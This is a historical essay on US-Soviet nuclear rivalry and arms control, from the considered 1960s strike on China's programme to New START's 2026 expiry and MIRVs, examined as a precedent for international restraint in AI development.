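The United States and the Soviet Union had both had nuclear weapons for more than a decade when the American government again considered a preventive attack, this time on China. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the episode from declassified documents. John F. Kennedy feared that a nuclear China would undermine the American position in Asia. One of his advisers recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese test was likely to be the worst event of the 1960s.

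Kennedy hoped that the Soviet Union, which had fallen out with China, would help stop the Chinese nuclear programme or at least stand aside. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs sent the Pentagon's civilian leaders a list of possible measures, ranging from propaganda, sabotage and blockade to a small nuclear strike. They thought open military action by the United States alone was unrealistic, but that Soviet cooperation might make the difference between escalation and quick Chinese acquiescence. In July Kennedy instructed his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and said that having the bomb would make China more restrained, since countries without it shouted the loudest.

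The United States kept planning without him. The CIA studied dropping commandos from Taiwan on Chinese nuclear sites. In December the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for a conventional air attack, but it needed so many flights that they suggested looking into a nuclear attack instead.

The most careful analysis came from Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff. In a top-secret study of April 1964, he conceded that an attack would have advantages, such as removing an immediate reason for India to build its own bomb. But he thought it would delay China by only four or five years, and that China would probably rebuild underground and might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Johnson had already concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could strike China and China could not strike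 back. He therefore judged the danger too small to justify the risks of an attack.

On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's chief advisers decided that it was better to let China test a bomb than to launch an unprovoked attack alone, and he agreed. They approached Moscow once more, but the Soviet ambassador treated a Chinese bomb as inevitable. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

An attack might well have failed to prevent China's first bomb. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, but American analysts had assumed it would use plutonium from a reactor they believed was at Baotou. Robert Johnson had said the Lanzhou plant might be impossible to complete, yet it had already produced its first weapons-grade material in January. A commando raid on Baotou would have left the source of the uranium intact, although some planners wanted to hit Lanzhou as well.

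The decision not to attack was a case of restraint, but Washington had spent more than a year looking for an acceptable way to stop China and had repeatedly sought Soviet help. Khrushchev's refusal to help, the election that November and the risk of a wider war in Asia all counted against an attack. So did Robert Johnson's argument that the United States could live with a nuclear-armed China, which proved reasonably sound. On the day of its test, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first.

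### Restraint or a lost monopoly?

If the superpowers had wanted only the ability to retaliate, their arsenals should have stopped growing far sooner. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the Department of Energy. Discover's *Numbers* puts the Soviet peak at around 45,000 in 1986. Kristensen and Norris attribute about 97 per cent of the roughly 125,000 warheads built since 1945 to the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia.

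*The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) traces the American build-up to competition among the armed services, a belief that technical superiority would bring security, and an idea of deterrence so flexible that it could justify almost any weapon. In the mid-1950s, the army alone told Congress that it needed 151,000 warheads. Norris considers such figures arbitrary. The Soviet Union eventually matched each American advance, from the hydrogen bomb to more accurate missiles, and each Soviet success gave the Americans a new problem to solve. *In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad, 1994) likewise describes American nuclear policy throughout the Cold War as a continuous search for superiority.

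The best argument for Hendrycks's reading is that superiority is different from monopoly. After 1949 neither superpower attacked the other to take away its bombs, although for several years the Soviet arsenal was small enough to make the idea tempting. The Soviet Union also kept its forces on lower alert than the United States did. Norris considers this very fortunate, since having both forces on hair-trigger alert would have been extremely dangerous in a crisis.

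The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to forgo a nuclear monopoly, and nothing suggests that either would have turned one down if it could have had one with little effort or risk. The American monopoly lasted until Soviet scientists built a bomb. The United States then chose to develop the hydrogen bomb without first asking whether Moscow would also renounce it. American leaders did refuse to start a war to keep their lead, but that is a narrower and less reassuring kind of restraint. It depended on the Soviet army's threat to Europe, the shortage of American bombs, the difficulty of locating Soviet targets, and two presidents' revulsion at the idea. If a disarming attack had looked quick and safe, only that revulsion would have held them back.

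The evidence therefore favours the second reading, in which the two countries raced and the monopoly simply ended. The agreements that Hendrycks cites began in 1963, when both sides had large arsenals and a monopoly was no longer possible. As a precedent for AI, they show what rivals may do after a bid for monopoly has failed, whereas he proposes that rivals forgo such a bid while each may still hope to win.

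## How did the United States and the Soviet Union come to limit their weapons?

The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. Nearly 23 years passed before it and the United States agreed, in May 1972, to limit their strategic arms, the long-range nuclear weapons that each could use to strike the other's homeland. They had signed narrower agreements in the 1960s, mostly to manage crises and to keep other countries from getting the bomb. The deepest cuts began only in 1987, when the Soviet economy was in trouble and its leader had stopped believing that small nuclear advantages mattered.

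*Arms control* means agreements between rivals to limit weapons, their testing or their use. Theorists such as Schelling and Halperin hoped it would make both sides safer. The governments that negotiated the agreements also had other aims, and historians disagree about which mattered most.

### The agreements of the 1960s

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States blockaded Cuba to force out Soviet nuclear missiles, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev sometimes took many hours to arrive. The following June their governments agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. A hotline is a *confidence-building measure*, a voluntary step that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting any weapons.

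In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests remained legal, and both superpowers continued them for more than 25 years. The treaty was a bigger obstacle for countries that did not yet have a bomb.

According to Cameron's *What History Can Teach* (2020), West Germany was the country that most worried both superpowers. In 1958 and 1961, Khrushchev issued ultimatums demanding that Western forces leave Berlin. Trachtenberg traces them partly to a Soviet fear that West Germany would get nuclear weapons and try to overturn the division of Germany, which no treaty had settled. Dean Rusk, the American Secretary of State, thought Moscow might treat a West German bomb as grounds for war. Under an unwritten bargain that came with the test ban, West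 Germany would do without the bomb, the Soviet Union would leave West Berlin alone, and the United States would keep a large force in West Germany more or less permanently.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, while the five that had already tested them could keep theirs. The nuclear powers promised only to pursue disarmament, with no deadlines or numerical limits.

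China's 1964 test showed that a very poor country could build a nuclear bomb. A US government committee led by Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, feared that India and Egypt would build one next and that it would then be hard to stop West Germany from doing the same. Soviet officials signalled that they were worried too.

West Germany was the main obstacle to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States had been planning a NATO fleet of missile-armed ships with multinational crews, which would have given West Germany a role in the alliance's nuclear forces. It quietly dropped the plan in the second half of 1966. The Soviet Union, in turn, stopped pressing for a ban on NATO's existing arrangements, under which allied troops trained to deliver American nuclear weapons in wartime. The treaty took effect in 1970, although India, Pakistan, Israel, Brazil and South Africa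 refused to sign, and France and China did not join for decades.

None of these agreements took a single weapon away from either superpower.

### SALT I and the limits on missile defence

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969. In Moscow in May 1972, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements, together known as SALT I.

The Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The United States could keep about 1,050 land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union 1,618. The limits for submarine launchers were 656 and 740, rising to 710 and 950 if a side dismantled older launchers. The Soviet Union was allowed more launchers, but the agreement did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on each missile, and the United States led in both.

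The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty had no end date. It allowed each country only two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one, so neither country could defend its whole territory.

A missile defence is most useful to the side that strikes first. Suppose that each side has 1,000 single-warhead missiles and one builds a defence that can stop 100. The defence would do little against a full attack, but if its owner struck first and destroyed 900 of the other side's missiles, it could stop the remaining 100. In a crisis, the owner would then have a reason to attack, and its rival would have a reason to fire before it lost its missiles. In peacetime, the rival would probably build more missiles to make sure that some got through. Limits on defence were therefore meant to help with both crisis stability and arms race stability.

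Reagan rejected this reasoning in March 1983, when he announced the programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a planned missile defence based partly in space. He wanted to replace stability based on the threat of retaliation with "a truly lasting stability" based on defence. But a shield good enough to stop a weakened retaliation would exist long before one that could stop a full attack, so the most dangerous stage would come first.

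Of all the Cold War agreements, the ABM Treaty is the closest to what Hendrycks proposes for AI. Two rivals renounced a capability that might have left one at the mercy of the other, before either had it. But neither gave up much that it expected to get. According to *Negotiating Primacy*, a Soviet scientific committee had by October 1967 judged a national missile defence technically impossible and closed the project to build one. Nixon's missile defence programme passed the Senate by a single vote in August 1969, after critics attacked its cost and doubted that it would work. A government that believed it was two years from a working defence would have found it much harder to give up, and a government close to superintelligence would face the same difficulty.

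American and Soviet naval leaders also signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement at the Moscow summit. Their warships had shadowed each other at close range for years, and some had collided. The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, signal their intentions and refrain from mock attacks. It addressed the danger that a local accident would turn into a confrontation between governments but, like the hotline, did not limit weapons.

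### From limits to cuts

President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed a second SALT treaty in 1979, but the Senate never approved it. By then the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, a missile that could hit Western Europe but not the mainland United States. NATO responded by deciding to station new American missiles in Europe, while offering talks about both the Soviet and American missiles.

Those talks eventually produced the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987. As Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* notes, the treaty eliminated a whole category of missiles. The two countries had to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846.

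The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) of July 1991 was the first to make large cuts in long-range weapons. Each side could keep 1,600 missiles and bombers carrying a total of 6,000 warheads, with no more than 4,900 of those on ballistic missiles. The table compares the two sides' positions when talks resumed in 1985 with the final terms.

| Issue | American position in 1985 | Soviet position in 1985 | Outcome in 1991 |
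|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence and space weapons | No new limits | New limits as a condition of any cuts | No new limits |
| Heavy land-based missiles | Deeper cuts than for other weapons | No special cuts | Soviet force halved, from 308 to 154 |
| Sea-launched cruise missiles | No limits | Ban those with a range above 600 km | Separate pledges to deploy no more than 880 nuclear ones each, with no verification |
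| Air-launched cruise missiles | Permit them | Ban those with a range above 600 km | Permitted, under generous counting rules |
| Mobile land-based missiles | Ban them | Permit them | Permitted, with up to 1,100 warheads |

The Soviet Union gradually softened its position on missile defence. Gorbachev began by demanding a ban on weapons in space. At Reykjavik in October 1986, he and Reagan came close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons, but the talks broke down because Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI research to the laboratory for ten years and Reagan refused. In September 1989 the Soviet Union stopped making a START treaty conditional on new limits in space.

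The counting rules also favoured the United States. A B-52 bomber with room for 20 cruise missiles counted as carrying ten, and a bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead however many bombs it carried. An internal Soviet analysis estimated that the United States could deploy more than 8,300 warheads and the Soviet Union about 7,400 under a nominal limit of 6,000.

### What made agreement possible?

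The Cuban missile crisis explains the timing of the 1963 agreements fairly well. It exposed how slowly the two leaders could communicate, and Cameron writes that failure in Cuba persuaded Khrushchev that confrontation had run its course. The crisis made both governments more careful with each other, but it did not make either content with fewer weapons. The Soviet Union then began an enormous build-up of intercontinental missiles, and the first limits on strategic arms were still almost ten years away.

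The build-up mattered more for SALT, because it brought the Soviet Union to rough parity. Moscow put off President Johnson's proposals for serious talks until late in his term. It became more interested as it caught up, and the historian Vladislav Zubok thinks it wanted to use its new strength to gain diplomatic standing. Parity also gave Washington a reason to talk. Nixon wrote to Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, that the Soviets had closed the gap and that the United States had to keep them from pulling ahead.

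A freeze suits a state that has caught up, or one that fears being overtaken, much better than a state that is still behind. This helps explain why the Soviet government, with far fewer missiles, would not discuss a freeze. But some kinds of agreement did not require parity. The United States was well ahead when it signed the test ban, and Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Senate that the ban might increase the American lead, because Americans were better at testing underground.

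Survivable forces made limits less risky, because a rival that hides a few dozen extra missiles gains very little against a country that can retaliate after any attack. By 1963, Kennedy had concluded that even an American first strike could not meaningfully limit the damage from Soviet retaliation. Because cheating would gain so little, SALT came much closer to Jervis's standard for a good agreement than the Baruch Plan had.

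Soviet planners felt less secure. By 1979 they had strengthened their missile silos enough for about 300 land-based missiles to survive an American attack, although American analysts thought the number might be as high as 650. Even 300 missiles, many with several warheads, could have devastated the United States. In May 1987 Gorbachev told the Politburo (the Soviet leadership committee) that nobody would attack a country able to inflict unacceptable damage in return. If Soviet leaders began counting rifles, he said, they could forget about building socialism. His confidence in Soviet retaliation allowed him to make concessions that his generals disliked.

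Cost was a weaker influence until the 1980s. The arms race had been expensive from the beginning, yet in the 1960s the Soviet leadership responded to American superiority by building more missiles. Under Gorbachev, economic pressure became much harder to resist. He said in February 1988 that his reforms could not succeed without a significant reduction in military spending. In the summer of 1991 he hurried to settle the last START disputes on American terms, hoping that the G7, the group of leading Western economies, would give him financial aid at its meeting. Economic weakness explains a good deal about when the Soviet Union signed and how much it conceded. But a leader who took small nuclear advantages more seriously might have cut other spending instead of nuclear weapons.

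In Washington, domestic politics often decided whether presidents negotiated. By 1969 opposition to the Vietnam War was growing into a wider revolt against military spending, and Nixon saw from the one-vote margin on missile defence that Congress might not fund new weapons to match the Soviet ones. By late 1970 he had failed to end the war, and his approaches to China had stalled. He needed a success, so the White House speeded up the arms talks.

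Reagan faced similar pressure from American and European movements to freeze or abolish nuclear weapons. In April 1982 his Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, told him that a dramatic proposal would put him "on the side of the Angels". That December, the House of Representatives voted against funding production of the MX, a new land-based missile that the administration badly wanted. Reagan got a smaller version of the programme through Congress the following year, partly by presenting new missiles and arms control as a single plan for stability.

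But domestic politics could also lead a government to spend more on some weapons to win support for limiting others. Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, thought the country would accept SALT I only if the American arsenal was improved. The administration went ahead with work on the MX missile, the B-1 bomber and a new submarine missile, partly to win over the Pentagon and conservatives.

The superpowers' wish to keep other states from getting the bomb explains much of the test ban and even more of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. McNamara thought as many as seven countries besides West Germany might soon have nuclear weapons, among them Japan, Sweden and Israel. Each new arsenal would reduce the influence of both superpowers and could draw them into somebody else's war. They could cooperate against that danger while competing with each other, because the restrictions fell mainly on third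 parties. Limits on their own missiles were much harder to agree on, and the shared fear of proliferation had little direct effect on the numbers in SALT I.

### Stability, dominance or advantage?

Much writing on arms control explains the agreements as a joint pursuit of strategic stability. The best evidence for this is the ABM Treaty, which did almost exactly what Schelling and Halperin's theory recommended. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, defended SALT I to the Senate in these terms. Schelling approved of the 1972 agreements, although by 1985 he complained that arms control had "gone off the tracks".

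His complaint points to the main weakness of this explanation. The Interim Agreement capped launchers, which were the targets in a first strike, but allowed the number and accuracy of attacking warheads to grow. Limiting those warheads mattered most for stability, so their omission suggests that stability was not the negotiators' overriding aim. Nixon privately doubted that mutual vulnerability was a sound basis for peace, and Soviet negotiators did not describe their aims in terms of strategic stability during SALT.

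Cameron offers a second explanation, that the superpowers used arms control to contain threats to their joint dominance of world politics. They feared that a nuclear West Germany, newly armed states in Asia and the Middle East, or restless allies could upset the balance between them and lead to war. The bargains over Berlin and NATO's nuclear arrangements fit this account very well. So does the suspicion among many smaller countries that the superpowers were running the world between them. West Germany did not ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1975.

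The case is less direct for SALT. Cameron argues that Nixon wanted to halt the Soviet build-up because it was weakening America's promise to defend its allies, who might otherwise make their own deals with Moscow or build their own bombs. The same promise gave Washington a reason to keep developing better weapons, since it had told its allies that American forces were superior. This accounts for why the United States signed limits while modernising its arsenal, which the stability theory cannot easily explain. But in both 1969 and 1972, Nixon's troubles with Congress seem to have affected the talks more immediately than his worries about allies.

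In *Negotiating Primacy*, Cameron's 2025 study of the START talks, arms control looks more like another way to compete. The United States demanded deep cuts in the heavy Soviet missiles that it called destabilising, while protecting its own increasingly accurate submarine-launched missiles. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Reagan in 1987, "We want to affect their force structure." Gorbachev complained that American concessions were "just sunflower seeds" compared with his own.

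This explanation fits the terms of START I better than either of the others. It rests largely on minutes and memoranda that officials wrote for one another, which are better evidence of motives than speeches about peace. The United States got most of what it wanted on four of the five issues in the table. It clearly lost only on mobile missiles, and even there the rules confined the missiles to small areas in peacetime, which made them easier to find.

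Cameron probably goes too far, though, in concluding that stability had no significant independent influence on the outcome. The heavy missiles were dangerous because each carried ten warheads in a silo that an enemy could destroy, so its owner would be tempted to fire early. Cameron acknowledges that any agreement based on survivable forces could legitimately have sought to limit them. Experts in the Soviet foreign ministry wanted to rely less on heavy missiles and more on mobile missiles, submarines and bombers, and they supported concessions that would push their own military in that direction. The Americans eventually accepted Soviet mobile missiles even though they had no effective way to target them.

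American ambition also cannot explain why the Soviet Union accepted unfavourable terms. The explanation lies in the Soviet economy and in Gorbachev's view that nuclear advantages had little meaning once each side could destroy the other. The historian Michael Krepon says Gorbachev made concessions "in a currency he didn't believe in". The United States could bargain for advantage because the Soviet Union no longer thought that advantage was dangerous.

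The motives for the agreements varied. In the 1960s the superpowers cooperated mostly to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1972 each gave up a missile defence it was unlikely to be able to build and accepted a freeze it could live with, while keeping the technologies in which it hoped to do well. By 1991 the bargaining had become very unequal. A treaty can make war less likely even if its signatories had other aims, and the ABM Treaty may have done so for thirty years. It is hard to be sure, because missile defence might not have worked well enough to protect either country even without the treaty.

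### The end of New START

The United States and Russia gradually gave up the system of limits after the Cold War. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, and Russia then abandoned START II, a 1993 agreement that would have banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. The INF Treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of violating it and withdrew.

By then the only remaining treaty on the two countries' strategic weapons was New START, which they had signed in 2010 and extended in 2021. Its main limits, according to VietNamNet, were 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers on each side. On-site inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. In 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty but said it would keep to the numerical limits.

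New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries without a bilateral limit on strategic offensive arms for the first time in decades (Lewis and Stein, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). Lewis and Stein also mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the governments discussed a replacement. Russia had offered to keep the main limits in place temporarily. Washington preferred to seek a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), published when the six months were up.

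China has always refused to join talks on three-way reductions, because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Russia wants any future talks to take account of British and French weapons. Both positions are understandable, but including all three countries would turn a negotiation between two roughly equal powers into one among five very unequal ones, without the parity that made SALT possible. Equal limits for all five would either permit a large Chinese build-up or require cuts that Washington and Moscow have never considered.

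Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In the Xinhua text of their declaration, they repeated the 1985 statement by Reagan and Gorbachev that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. They set no limits and, as Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported, gave no timetable. According to RIA Novosti's *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям* (2026), the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the next day that the meeting might be a starting point but that there were no grounds to expect formal arms control talks with the United States, with or without China. As of the end of 2026, no treaty limits how many strategic nuclear weapons the United States and Russia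 may deploy.

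## Where did the rivalry go once some weapons were limited?

After SALT I froze the number of missile launchers in 1972, both superpowers put more warheads on each missile and made them much more accurate. These improvements gave each side more reason to strike first than extra launchers alone would have. The two countries also competed in space and over living standards, where losing did much less harm to a country's security. Hendrycks's proposal for AI assumes that rivals can close off one kind of competition and safely continue others, but whether they can depends on which kinds they continue.

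In mid-1969, a few months before the SALT talks opened, Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, warned a White House meeting that an agreement that left some weapons out would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) shows that Kissinger expected the same effect and welcomed it. In June 1972 Kissinger told senators that the agreement had confined the competition to technology, where he thought the United States had a significant advantage.

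### More warheads on the same missiles

The most important competition still permitted was in multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs. A missile with MIRVs carries several warheads and sends each to a different target. Some earlier missiles also carried several warheads, but these all fell around a single target. The United States began testing MIRVs in 1968. It deployed them in 1970 on the Minuteman III, a land-based missile with three warheads, and soon afterwards on the Poseidon, a submarine-launched missile with about ten. The Soviet Union followed in 1974 and 1975, according to the CIA's *US-USSR Offensive Strategic Force Balance Evolution and Measurement 1965-1976* (1976).

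The table gives estimates from Norris, Arkin and Cochran (1987), in *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1987*.

| End of year | US missiles and bombers | US warheads | Soviet missiles and bombers | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2,100 | 4,960 | 1,835 | 2,375 |
| 1972 | 2,167 | 7,601 | 2,207 | 2,747 |
| 1975 | 2,106 | 9,828 | 2,515 | 3,391 |
| 1980 | 2,022 | 10,608 | 2,545 | 7,494 |

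During the 1970s, the American warhead total more than doubled and the Soviet total more than tripled. Nearly all the American growth came from putting more warheads on missiles. The United States had 1,710 long-range missiles with 1,900 warheads in 1970, and 1,646 missiles with 7,040 warheads in 1980. The Defense Department published lower totals, partly because it counted fewer bombs per bomber, but these also rose steeply, from 4,000 American and 1,800 Soviet warheads at the end of 1970 to 9,200 and 6,000 at the start of 1980.

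This growth began before SALT I. President Johnson had already decided to go ahead with MIRVs, and nearly half of the decade's increase in American warheads had happened by the end of 1972. But the agreement still allowed warhead numbers to grow and made adding them more attractive, because a government that could not add missiles could still cover more targets cheaply by putting more warheads on each one. MIRVs had been meant partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. The ABM Treaty removed most of that need, yet the United States kept deploying MIRVs.

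In *A New Approach to Arms Control*, an essay in Time, Kissinger later wrote that the Nixon administration had not stopped MIRVs because they were the only new offensive programme Congress had funded at a time when the Soviet Union was rapidly building missiles. The administration also doubted that Soviet warheads would soon be accurate enough to threaten American silos, and Moscow had ignored hints about discussing a ban. The administration's judgement about Soviet warheads was poor. Smith's agency had predicted in 1969 that the largest Soviet missiles could carry eight warheads each by 1978.

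Historians still disagree about whether restraint would have been wiser. In *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs* (Krepon, Wheeler and Mason, 2016), the American scholars Brendan Green and Austin Long argue that successive administrations had serious reasons to continue with MIRVs. Those administrations feared that without them the balance would seem to tilt towards Moscow, which might unsettle America's allies and encourage Soviet threats. The Russian analysts Alexey Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin reply in the same volume that successfully constraining MIRVs around 1970 would have made the rivalry far less intense and dangerous.

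The numbers give some support to both. Kissinger had told the senators that the American lead in warheads would last as long as the five-year agreement, and in 1977 the United States still had more than twice as many as the Soviet Union. But by then Soviet land-based missiles carried more warheads than American ones, and by 1980 more than twice as many. These warheads worried American planners most because they could reach American silos quickly. Green and Long explain why the overall American lead looked valuable at the time, but it soon narrowed, and by 1987 the United States had only about 23 per cent more warheads. The danger to both sides' silos lasted for the rest of the Cold War. According to Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009), Kissinger said in December 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about "the implications of a MIRVed world".

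### Why MIRVs reward striking first

Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, and a warhead has a 0.8 chance of destroying the silo it attacks. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires all 100 can expect to destroy 80 missiles, leaving itself with none and the other side with 20. Sending two warheads at each silo would be even worse for the attacker, because it could attack only 50 silos and would leave 52 missiles intact on average.

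Now suppose that each missile carries ten warheads. The attacker can fire 20 missiles and send two warheads at every silo. Each silo has a 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 chance of surviving, so the victim keeps about 4 missiles while the attacker keeps 80.

| Warheads per missile | Chance that a warhead destroys its target | Missiles the attacker fires | Missiles the victim has left | Missiles the attacker has left |
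|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 100 | 35 | 0 |

In the first row, each missile the attacker fires destroys 0.8 of an enemy missile, so attacking weakens the attacker more than the victim. In the second row, each one destroys 4.8. Both sides start with the same number of missiles and the same number of warheads, so an equal freeze does not remove the advantage of going first. Kissinger made this point in Time, arguing that a "freeze" would preserve a precarious situation.

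The victim's last 4 missiles would still carry 40 warheads, enough to destroy dozens of cities, so a government that expected peace would gain nothing by attacking. Attacking becomes tempting in a crisis, because leaders may think war is likely whatever they do and would much rather be the side with 80 missiles than the side with 4. Each government also knows that the other is thinking this way, which is the situation Schelling and Halperin feared.

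The real forces came close to the example in one respect. Once the Soviet Union had deployed all 308 of its SS-18 missiles, each with up to ten warheads, it had nearly three SS-18 warheads for every American silo. On paper, about 211 of these missiles could have sent two warheads at each of the 1,054 American land-based missiles.

MIRVs made a first strike more tempting but did not make it safe, because neither country kept all its warheads in silos. In 1980 only a fifth of American warheads were on land-based missiles, and nearly half were on submarines, most of which were at sea at any time. The Soviet Union was more exposed, with two-thirds of its warheads on land-based missiles and, by a 1976 CIA estimate, normally no more than 15 per cent of its missile submarines on patrol. Even so, the United States had too few land-based warheads in 1980 to send two at every Soviet silo.

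Kieninger cites some American intelligence projections that the Soviet Union would have as many as 14,000 warheads on land-based missiles by the mid-1980s. Norris and colleagues put the number in 1985 at about 6,400, less than half that. A government that believed the higher figure had more reason to build new weapons, and perhaps to fire early, than the real balance justified.

The United States eventually reversed course on land-based missiles. The Obama administration reduced each American missile of this type to a single warhead to give other countries less incentive to strike first (Peterson 2016, *The Second Coming of MIRVs*).

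### Accuracy

The last row of the example shows that MIRVs alone were not enough to destroy an enemy's missile force. If each warhead has only a 0.1 chance of destroying a silo, an attacker can fire all its missiles, send ten warheads at every silo and still leave 35 silos intact. Missiles in the 1950s and 1960s were so inaccurate that an attacker would have run out of them before destroying the enemy's force, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* explains.

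Better aim changed this. A warhead must land very close to a silo to destroy it, because blast weakens steeply with distance. Halving a warhead's miss distance does about as much damage to a silo as making the explosion eight times as powerful. In the 1970s, Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* reported that American warheads could land within a quarter of a mile of a target and Soviet ones within half a mile at best. The Soviet Union compensated with more powerful warheads. It needed three missiles with 25-megaton warheads to hit the same targets as one Minuteman III, whose three warheads had a combined yield of 0.6 megatons.

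SALT I did not limit missile accuracy, which would have been hard to do because a satellite can photograph a silo but not the guidance system inside a missile. Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, told him that under the agreement the United States could stay ahead "at a very small price" by making the Minuteman more accurate.

Maurer (2018), in *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control*, argues that this was part of a deliberate strategy. Without limits, the Soviet Union could have responded to better American missiles by building more of its own. A cap on numbers prevented this, so each improvement in quality was worth more. For some years the Soviet Union could still offset this advantage, because its missiles were larger and could carry more warheads each. American negotiators therefore pressed for limits on size as well, and largely got them in START I.

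The move from quantity to quality also made the balance harder to judge. In the mid-1960s the United States led by every simple measure. By 1976, the CIA found, the Soviet Union led in the number of missiles and bombers and in the weight its missiles could carry, while the United States led in warheads and in the ability to destroy hardened targets. Supporters of new weapons in both countries could therefore point to a measure by which their side was losing, an argument they would not have had if the arsenals had been simpler.

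### Cruise missiles and precise conventional weapons

A cruise missile is a small pilotless jet that flies close to the ground, where radar has trouble detecting it, and corrects its course on the way. Putting these missiles on bombers let the United States add weapons without adding bombers. Between 1981 and 1987, its bomber force shrank from 376 aircraft to 361, while the number of bombs and missiles assigned to it rose from 3,568 to 5,070. The INF Treaty later banned ground-launched cruise missiles of intermediate range, but not those launched from ships or aircraft. Maurer thinks this suited the United States, which had the stronger navy and better-placed allies.

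Cruise missiles were less clearly destabilising than accurate MIRVs. They fly at roughly the speed of an airliner, so a long-range attack takes hours, which makes them a poor way to destroy missiles that can launch in minutes. But the country under attack might not detect them before they arrive.

From the 1970s the United States also invested in precise conventional weapons, hoping to offset the larger Soviet army with its lead in electronics, precision manufacturing and computing. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, told Congress in January 1981 that technology could be "a force multiplier". If NATO could stop a Soviet invasion without nuclear weapons, it would have less reason to use them early in a war. But conventional weapons that could destroy a headquarters or an airfield could also help disarm an opponent, and the nuclear treaties did not count them. In 1984 Marshal Nikolai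 Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, warned that the newest conventional weapons were approaching nuclear ones in effectiveness.

Research on missile defence continued too. In June 1972, a month after Nixon signed the ABM Treaty, Laird told the Senate that the United States would "vigorously pursue" the technology. The treaty's ban on deployment usefully delayed the competition, but neither side stopped wanting the weapon, and the competition resumed when Reagan announced his missile defence programme in 1983.

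### From Sputnik to the Moon

The space race, the best-known peaceful contest of the Cold War, started with a military rocket. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a version of the R-7, its first intercontinental missile. The United States later sent astronauts into orbit on versions of its Atlas and Titan missiles. *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1945-1996* (Norris and Cochran, 1997) lists all three missiles among the superpowers' nuclear forces, with the R-7 under its Western name, SS-6.

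In *Promethean Rivalry*, Drexel treats the space race mainly as a contest for prestige. He argues that neither Sputnik nor the Moon landing brought direct military or economic benefits. This is true of the Moon landing, but it understates Sputnik's effect. The satellite could do little more than send a radio signal, but its launch showed that the Soviet Union had a rocket powerful enough to carry a warhead to the United States.

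Many Americans wrongly concluded that they were falling behind in missiles, and Khrushchev encouraged the idea by boasting about Soviet production. The supposed "missile gap" was an issue in the 1960 presidential election. Norris and colleagues estimate that the United States had 12 intercontinental missiles at the end of 1960 and the Soviet Union had 4. Two years later the United States had 203 and the Soviet Union 30, which left the Soviet leadership with a real gap to close. In its first years the space race fed the arms race, partly through shared rockets but even more through what each launch seemed to reveal about missile strength.

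The contest became safer as its goal moved further from military use. In May 1961 Kennedy called for a Moon landing by the end of the decade, and Apollo 11 landed in July 1969. The Saturn V rocket that launched it was enormous and took hours to fuel on an open pad, so it would have been useless as a weapon. The Soviet Union lost this race without becoming any easier to attack. It turned to space stations, and in July 1975 an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit.

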